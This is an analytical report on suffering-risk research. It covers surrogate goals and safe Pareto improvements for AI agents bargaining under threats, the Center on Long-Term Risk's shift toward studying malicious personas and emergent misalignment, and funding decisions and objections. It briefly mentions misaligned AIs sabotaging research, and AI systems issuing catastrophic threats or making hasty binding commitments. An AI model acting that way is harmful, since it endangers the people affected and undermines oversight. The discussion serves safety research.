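Safe Pareto improvements address a different danger, that AI systems will threaten or fight one another. In economics, a Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. DiGiovanni defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how parties bargain that benefits them all, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

One version is a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions, and Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the ads. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting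 her way.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, that the ads would cost Bob $500, and that his agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time.

| | Agent gives in (60%) | Agent refuses (40%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of ads: Bob | −$300 | −$500 | −$380 |
| Threat of ads: Alice | +$300 | −$100 | +$140 |
| Threat to burn money: Bob | −$300 | $0 | −$180 |
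| Threat to burn money: Alice | +$300 | −$100 | +$140 |

Alice expects to make $140 either way, while Bob's expected loss falls by $200. If powerful AI systems were bargaining, the original threat might be to create a billion suffering minds, and the surrogate threat might be to waste the same computing power on meaningless calculations.

The agent has to respond to both threats in almost exactly the same way. If it gave in to the money-burning threat only half the time, Alice would expect just $100 from that threat and would go back to threatening to buy ads. Even if it responds identically to both, she has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that the agent concede just as readily when the surrogate threat is slightly cheaper to carry out. If a threat to burn $99 worked as well as a threat to spend $100 on ads, Alice would expect to make an extra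 40 cents.

Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test ways of making language models respond to a surrogate threat as they would to the ordinary threat it replaces. Fine-tuning and a three-step method both worked much better than explaining the goal in a prompt. In the three-step method, a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then decides whether to give in after seeing only the translation. This method also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. In early tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the team had to add instructions before it could test the methods.

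A safe Pareto improvement can also help both sides when they disagree about who would have won. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| What the players choose | Ordinary game | With the improvement |
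|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new version, each player secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve". Both have already bound themselves to actions and payments that depend on what they write. These actions can include the second player conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never do this in the ordinary game. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays them 3, so they end up with 5 and 3.

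Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. In both versions, a player should dare only if the chance of the other daring is below one in six. They should therefore choose as they would have before, and no result is worse for either player. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. The scheme requires both players to be able to make binding commitments.

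### When the parties might refuse

Alice will accept a surrogate goal only if she trusts that Bob's agent really has it. She also has to consider that Bob might take more risks once he has less to fear from conflict. If Bob told his agent to give in only 30% of the time because the ads no longer worried him, Alice would expect to make just $20 and would reject the arrangement.

DiGiovanni therefore wants agents to make the same demands they would have made without the arrangement, but it is unclear how strict this rule must be. For example, an agent might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but might have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. Researchers don't yet know whether the counterpart should object.

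If the stricter rule is necessary, surrogate goals may work only when an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal would lose something if a threat were carried out, so it has a reason not to raise its demands.

AI systems might also commit themselves too early. DiGiovanni imagines two systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource before either can see what the other has done. Each might avoid promising to back down if their demands conflict, because the other could exploit the promise.

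Renegotiation is meant to limit the damage from clashing demands. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI insists on half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under a renegotiation rule, both keep their demands, but if neither gives way, they fight for control without the device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops this approach. DiGiovanni says the existing results show when each party would choose such a rule for itself, but rest on assumptions he would like to relax, including that the parties can verify how each would have responded to different commitments.

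Well-meant interventions could also be counterproductive. For example, training AI systems not to make hasty commitments might delay the commitments that a safe Pareto improvement requires.

DiGiovanni sees no clear reason for a misaligned AI to sabotage research on these arrangements, since every party gains from them. They could therefore reduce suffering even if alignment fails. But because every party gains, there is also reason to expect capable AI systems to adopt them by default. The reason to work on them now is that early AI systems, or the people in charge of those systems, might make mistakes that rule the arrangements out.

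### Who should do the work?

Gloor thinks alignment researchers may now be better placed than s-risk specialists to do much of this work. The first specialists chose the field because the outcomes would be so bad, so there was never much reason to expect them to be unusually good at designing safeguards. He thinks the most promising safeguards depend on how developers build and train advanced AI, which alignment researchers understand best. He acknowledges that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has begun working with language models, but thinks a significant gap remains.

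He therefore asks alignment researchers who like thinking about the whole course of the future to watch for chances to reduce s-risks, and warns them not to assume that specialists have "got it all covered". If each of the roughly 1,000 people in alignment and control spent 1% of their working time on s-risks, the total would equal ten full-time researchers, slightly more than CLR's staff of nine. But each person would have only two or three days a year, which is enough to check a design for sign errors but far too little to develop a theory of bargaining.

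Gloor argues that reducing s-risks is a separate task from alignment, even though it takes similar skills. If he is right, there may still be a role for a small group that works out what to look for and explains it to the people who build AI.

AI companies have their own reasons to do some of this work. A model that praises Nazis is bad for business as well as dangerous, so companies would study malicious behaviour even if nobody had heard of s-risks. They have much less reason to study how two superintelligent systems might bargain over a threat of torture.

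The history of surrogate goals supports both sides. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Baumann published the first blog post about them in 2017. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, his decoy, so a prominent alignment researcher could think of it without help from specialists. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite four earlier works on safe Pareto improvements, and every one has an author who has worked at CLR. Other researchers may have overlooked a useful tool, or they may have considered it and judged their time better spent elsewhere.

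### How CLR changed direction

CLR has moved closer to mainstream AI safety. It had long focused on conflict as a cause of s-risks, but its 2025 plan relied on experiments to persuade AI companies, government institutes and other safety researchers. Taylor and Cook considered experiments on the characters, or "personas", that models adopt, on how models behave in long interactions with one another, and on AI assistants for strategy research. They judged these topics by their tractability, the team's skills and the opportunities to work with outsiders.

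The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to study personas. It regards malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks, and thinks the concept helps researchers reason about how training in one setting affects behaviour in others. Many other groups also wanted to study personas, which made collaboration easier but made it harder to show that any particular result required CLR's involvement.

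CLR's theoretical work became more practical as well. Besides the proposals for AI companies, DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda includes tests of whether models endorse hasty commitments or fail to look for alternatives before a high-stakes decision. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to simulated negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents. He thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases. If the tests are uninformative, CLR would concentrate on theory and on preparing AI systems to help with it. DiGiovanni then described a workflow for the tests and invited others to collaborate in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026).

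There are small signs of outside interest. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped fund CLR's work on spite, hosted a seminar on safe Pareto improvements in March 2026. The foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) announced Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former CLR summer fellow, as the speaker, so even this interest came partly through CLR's network.

### What would show that specialists added something?

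CLR's best evidence of influence is that others have taken up its research on personas. Its supporters could say that CLR helped discover emergent misalignment because it had a special reason to worry about malice, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then worked on the problem. They could also point to Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting.

A sceptic would answer that the companies took up this work because it matters for ordinary safety. If another team would have discovered emergent misalignment six months later, CLR helped bring the discovery forward by six months. That reduces s-risks only if the earlier discovery affects how developers train the systems that eventually matter.

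The sceptic has the better case on inoculation prompting, because the simultaneous paper involving Anthropic is about the best evidence we can get of what would have happened without CLR. Companies have also taken up the work on emergent misalignment, which shows that CLR can contribute to research they value. But without a similar comparison, we can't tell whether they needed an s-risk group to find it.

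An experiment could test more directly whether specialists notice problems that others miss. Organisers could hide several errors in a design for an AI's goals, including one that would lead to vast suffering without making extinction more likely. Three groups would then look for safety problems: alignment researchers with no briefing, alignment researchers who had read a short briefing on s-risks, and s-risk specialists. If the unbriefed researchers found the suffering-related error as often as the other groups, specialists would add little to this kind of checking. If the briefed researchers did as well as the specialists and much better than the unbriefed group, the field would need good briefings more than a separate workforce.

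CLR could also test whether contacting companies affects what they do. Suppose it had a proposal for six companies and chose three at random to contact first. If contact made no difference and three of the six adopted the proposal within a year, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that they were the three CLR had contacted. Companies copy one another, so CLR should also ask any company that adopted the proposal without being contacted where its staff had heard of it.

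## What do funders, career advisers and critics conclude?

Donors and career advisers have to decide how much money and talent s-risk work deserves, and they know no more about its results than the researchers do. Few have published their reasons. 80,000 Hours has published the fullest judgement from outside the field.

### A cautious recommendation

In 2022, 80,000 Hours called s-risks a "potential highest priority area". The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, explains this as a problem that could rank as a top global challenge if people studied it more. In October 2025, the 80,000 Hours profile on s-risks had the rating "Sometimes recommended". By autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours listed s-risks under "Emerging priorities", along with space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Its "Core problems" included factory farming and loss of control over AI. The categories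 changed along with the ratings, so we can't conclude that 80,000 Hours has become less hopeful about s-risks.

The organisation calls its profile exploratory and has published little else on the subject. Its s-risks archive contains the profile, one blog post and nine podcast episodes, none of which has s-risks in its title.

80,000 Hours is cautious partly because it knows of few good opportunities and partly because it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. It suggests that s-risks might be unlikely because people may have strong incentives to prevent them, and because agents generally seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. It also gives reasons to worry. If humanity survives, it will probably settle space, and better technology would give anyone who wanted to cause suffering more ways to do it. It points to slavery and factory farming as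 precedents, and adds in a footnote that a flourishing future may require more conditions to be met than a miserable one. 80,000 Hours says that it doesn't know how likely s-risks are, and that the lack of research makes this hard to judge.

The guess also covers fewer futures than CLR's definition of an s-risk. A future can contain an s-risk even if happy beings vastly outnumber unhappy ones. Few people would call that future worse than extinction, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would. Two people with different values could therefore agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree about how likely a future worse than extinction is.

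Other advisers say less. Effective Thesis' *Preventing S-risks*, a guide for students choosing research topics, describes s-risks as speculative but gives reasons from history and current events to think they could happen. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, says in *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund* that the fund works in a high-impact area and takes a "reasonably promising approach", but that it has no further information about the fund's cost-effectiveness. It doesn't evaluate individual charities itself, so its listing isn't evidence that anyone has checked the fund's results.

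### Grants and the reasons behind them

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the assessment of grant applications for wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It has recommended about $3.1 million for CLR since 2021. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, has made larger commitments to related work. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* reports two of these commitments from 2021. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Longtermism"* includes a very small grant to Animal Ethics, a charity that studies the suffering of wild animals.

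| Funder | Recipient | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CLR | 2021 | $1,218,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CLR | 2023 | $1,327,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CLR | 2025 | $200,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CLR | 2026 | $362,000 | General support |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | $15 million | Support for the foundation |
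| Macroscopic Ventures | Carnegie Mellon University | 2021 | $3 million | A laboratory for cooperative AI |
| Good Ventures | Animal Ethics | 2023 | $6,100 | Longtermist animal welfare research |

CLR's 2026 grant combines $207,000 from Tallinn and $155,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The total of $362,000 is about 0.6% of the $63.64 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute in that round. The fund's grants table lists no reasons for any of its awards to CLR.

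These amounts don't show how tractable the funders think s-risks are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly changes its assessors, so the drop after 2023 may reflect different people's opinions. A grant also depends on how much an organisation asks for, what it has in reserve and what other donors will give, so even a funder who rated CLR highly might give it little if it couldn't use more money.

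The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants to outside researchers, students and organisations from 2018 to March 2026. It gives reasons for the first 20, which totalled about $1.16 million, but only briefly describes the 26 made since June 2022. The fund paid out roughly $170,000 in 2024 but only about $8,000 from the start of 2025 to March 2026, and it has not publicly explained the fall.

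CLR runs the fund and Baumann is one of its three managers, so the fund's grants aren't an independent endorsement of s-risk work. The managers' doubts are more informative, because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Their largest grant was $251,060 in 2021 to the University of Michigan, for the computer scientist Michael Wellman to study AI agents that bargain. They hoped his papers would draw attention to bargaining problems and that other researchers would use his tools. They disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was worth the risk.

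In 2019, the managers gave $20,000 to a team that had requested $75,000 to model races between AI developers. One reviewer was tentatively negative, and another doubted that such models could yet provide useful information about these races. The managers saw the grant mainly as an investment in the team's careers and thought it was unlikely to do harm.

The fund also paid for part of DiGiovanni's and Oesterheld's graduate studies, and for time off teaching so that Sauerberg could research safe Pareto improvements. All three have since published on that subject. This is decent evidence that small grants can help people become researchers in the field, although some of them might have done so anyway.

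### A small share as a hedge

One response to weak evidence is to put a small share of resources into s-risks in case the arguments are right. 80,000 Hours comes close to this position, since it keeps s-risks on its list of problems but directs most people to others.

How much a donor should give to s-risk work depends on the donor's budget. Suppose returns are logarithmic, and doubling the money for s-risk work would do 1% as much good as doubling the money for AI alignment and control. (Numbers in the rest of this section are invented unless a source is given.) The best split is then $1 for s-risk work for every $100 for alignment and control. If alignment and control get about $1 billion a year, s-risk work should get about $10 million, three times its current $3.3 million or so. A donor with $5 million should give all of it to s-risk work, while a foundation with $100 million should give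 about $7.6 million. If doubling the money for s-risk work would do only 0.1% as much good, it already has too much, and neither donor should give it anything.

Hedging therefore makes sense for a large foundation or a whole movement, but a small donor may do better to pick one side. The case for hedging also assumes that extra s-risk work does some good on average. If that work is as likely to backfire as to help, a small donation is no safer per dollar than a large one.

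Gloor replies that s-risks should be a top priority for anyone who cares most about suffering in the long-term future, if the work is tractable. People may therefore disagree with him about the size of the hedge because their values differ, even if they agree about probabilities and evidence.

### Work that also serves other goals

Other donors might support only projects that would be worthwhile even if the theory of s-risks were wrong. Macroscopic Ventures' stated interests would suit them. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the organization aims to reduce existential risks from conflict, prevent malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improve the welfare of AI systems. These areas match some of the main routes to s-risks, but someone who had never heard of s-risks could support all of them.

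Macroscopic Ventures says it puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments, including some for animal welfare. It has also funded work with narrower appeal. The EA Forum lists CLR among its past grantees, but doesn't give an amount or a reason.

Suppose a shared project, such as promoting cooperation between AI developers, does 2 units of good whatever happens and 2 more if the theory of s-risks is right. A specialised project does 10 units if the theory is right and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the theory a 20% chance should expect 2.4 units from the shared project and 2 from the specialised one. But if other people are 80% likely to pay for the shared project anyway, funding it adds only about 0.5 units in expectation.

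DiGiovanni replies this way when he argues that people with other goals will neglect some ways of reducing s-risks. He disagrees with donors who want broad benefits mostly about evidence, namely how well supported the theory is and what other people would fund anyway. They also disagree about values when a donor gives the extra benefits a great deal of weight.

### Waiting until people know more

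A donor could also invest money now and spend it when researchers understand advanced AI better. Gloor accepts that some safeguards may have to wait, and the Center for Reducing Suffering wants to build capacity in the meantime.

At 5% a year, $100,000 grows to about $163,000 in ten years. Waiting is then better if a dollar spent later does more than 61% as much good as one spent now. But if there is a 40% chance that the decisive period will be over by then, waiting is better only if a later dollar that arrives in time does slightly more good than one spent now.

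In 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk fund gave Jaime Sevilla £10,000 to work out when actions are time-sensitive. The fund's managers thought it was probably very difficult to get significant new insights from such basic research, and they didn't consider it a priority for reducing s-risks. They made the grant partly because a draft paper of his on another subject had impressed them.

DiGiovanni's guide suggests trying to influence lock-in, an approach he has since come to doubt, and putting future generations in a better position to respond to warnings. The second approach is compatible with delaying direct interventions, but it still requires spending on people and research before the warnings arrive.

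Donors who expect a decisive period soon have less reason to wait, as do those who doubt that another decade of research would show which projects help. Research groups may also lose people while donors wait, and a fund's investment returns don't reflect that loss.

### Suffering that people can see

The strongest practical alternative is to help beings who are suffering now. Factory farming is an obvious choice for people who put suffering first, and 80,000 Hours lists it as a core problem. Campaigners can see whether they have succeeded, and Kollin and colleagues' theory of bracketing also favours helping beings in the near term.

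80,000 Hours' figures imply that the cage-free egg campaign spared a billion hens for $85 million, or about 12 hens per dollar. At that rate, another $1 million would spare about 12 million hens, although the next campaign may be less successful. If preventing a particular s-risk would do as much good as sparing 10¹⁵ hens, spending the $1 million on s-risks would be better only if it lowered the probability of that outcome by more than one in 85 million.

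There are no good estimates of how much $1 million would reduce an s-risk, but Tarsney's figures for extinction risk show how widely such estimates can vary.

| Reduction in probability for $1 million | Equivalent in hens spared | Compared with the egg campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ (Tarsney's pessimistic estimate) | 20 | 600,000 times worse |
| One in 85 million | 12 million | The same |
| One in ten million (implied by another estimate Tarsney mentions) | 100 million | About 8 times better |

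Even on the favourable estimate, the project may do less good than the egg campaign if it could backfire. If it has a 55% chance of lowering the probability by one in ten million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit falls to the equivalent of 10 million hens, slightly less than the egg campaign's.

Advocates of s-risk work can reply that 10¹⁵ is far too low for an outcome of astronomical size, and a larger number would indeed reverse the comparison. They can also cite DiGiovanni's argument that later generations may abolish ordinary suffering without our help. But a hen caged today will be dead long before then, and someone who helps her doesn't have to predict what later generations will do.

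The two kinds of work can overlap. In 2020, the CLR Fund gave Animal Ethics $47,409 to bring work on wild animal suffering into academia and the wider animal movement. Its managers tentatively believed presenting the issue carefully could have a lasting effect on people's moral outlook. They also worried that some activists might do harm, for example by campaigning to destroy rainforests. Before giving more, they wanted to check whether work on wild animal suffering was robustly valuable. A year earlier, they had given the Wild Animal Initiative $39,200 for research on wild animal welfare. They didn't think the research contributed to the fund's main priorities, but they thought it might increase concern about suffering, and they had plenty of money to give.

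People on both sides of this dispute may share suffering-focused values. They disagree mainly about evidence, especially whether an estimate that nobody can check should ever outweigh results that people can observe. Their probabilities matter too, because even someone who heavily discounts such estimates would choose s-risk work if the estimated chance of preventing an s-risk were high enough.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

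Critics can also reject the whole area as a bet on tiny probabilities with enormous stakes. Rozas raises this objection but doesn't abandon the subject. 80,000 Hours doesn't raise it, and its guess about outcomes worse than extinction allows for a probability high enough to take seriously.

The worry is that ranking projects by expected value will always put the most extravagant story first. Suppose project A lowers the probability of an outcome containing a million units of suffering by one in a thousand, and project B lowers the probability of an outcome containing 10¹⁸ units by one in a trillion. A prevents 1,000 units in expectation and B prevents a million, so B looks a thousand times better. If B's effect were one in a quadrillion, the two would be equal. No one has evidence that could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, and anyone who wanted B to rank higher could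 assume a larger future.

A simple remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but it is hard to apply consistently. If the threshold is one in a million, an s-risk with a 1% probability is well above it. But if we divide that risk into 100,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in ten million. We would then ignore every scenario, and therefore the whole risk, merely because we described it in more detail.

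The remedy also fails when many people contribute to the same project. Suppose 10,000 donors could together reduce that s-risk from 1% to 0.9%. Each donor would lower it by one in ten million, so a donor who followed the rule would give nothing. If they all followed it, they would fail to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Similarly, one vote rarely decides an election, but most people don't consider voting fanatical.

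A critic who objects that the probability is too small needs to say which probability they mean. One person's chance of making the difference can be tiny even when the danger is substantial and the joint effort is likely to reduce it. The objection is much stronger when the danger itself is improbable, or when even the whole field working together would have almost no chance of affecting it.

Another remedy is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can count. With a limit of a billion units, project A would still prevent 1,000 units in expectation, while project B would prevent only a thousandth of a unit. But once an outcome is bad enough, adding another trillion tormented minds would then make it no worse. Many people would find that hard to accept, especially those with suffering-focused views.

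If Daniel is right that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, or Baumann is right to put them at 0.1% or more, they are too likely for the objection to succeed. But neither estimate shows that anyone's work can change that probability by more than a negligible amount.

Critics and researchers may disagree about whether the true probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion. If they instead agree on one in a billion but only one side would act on it, they disagree about how to make decisions when the stakes are enormous, and better evidence about AI wouldn't settle that.
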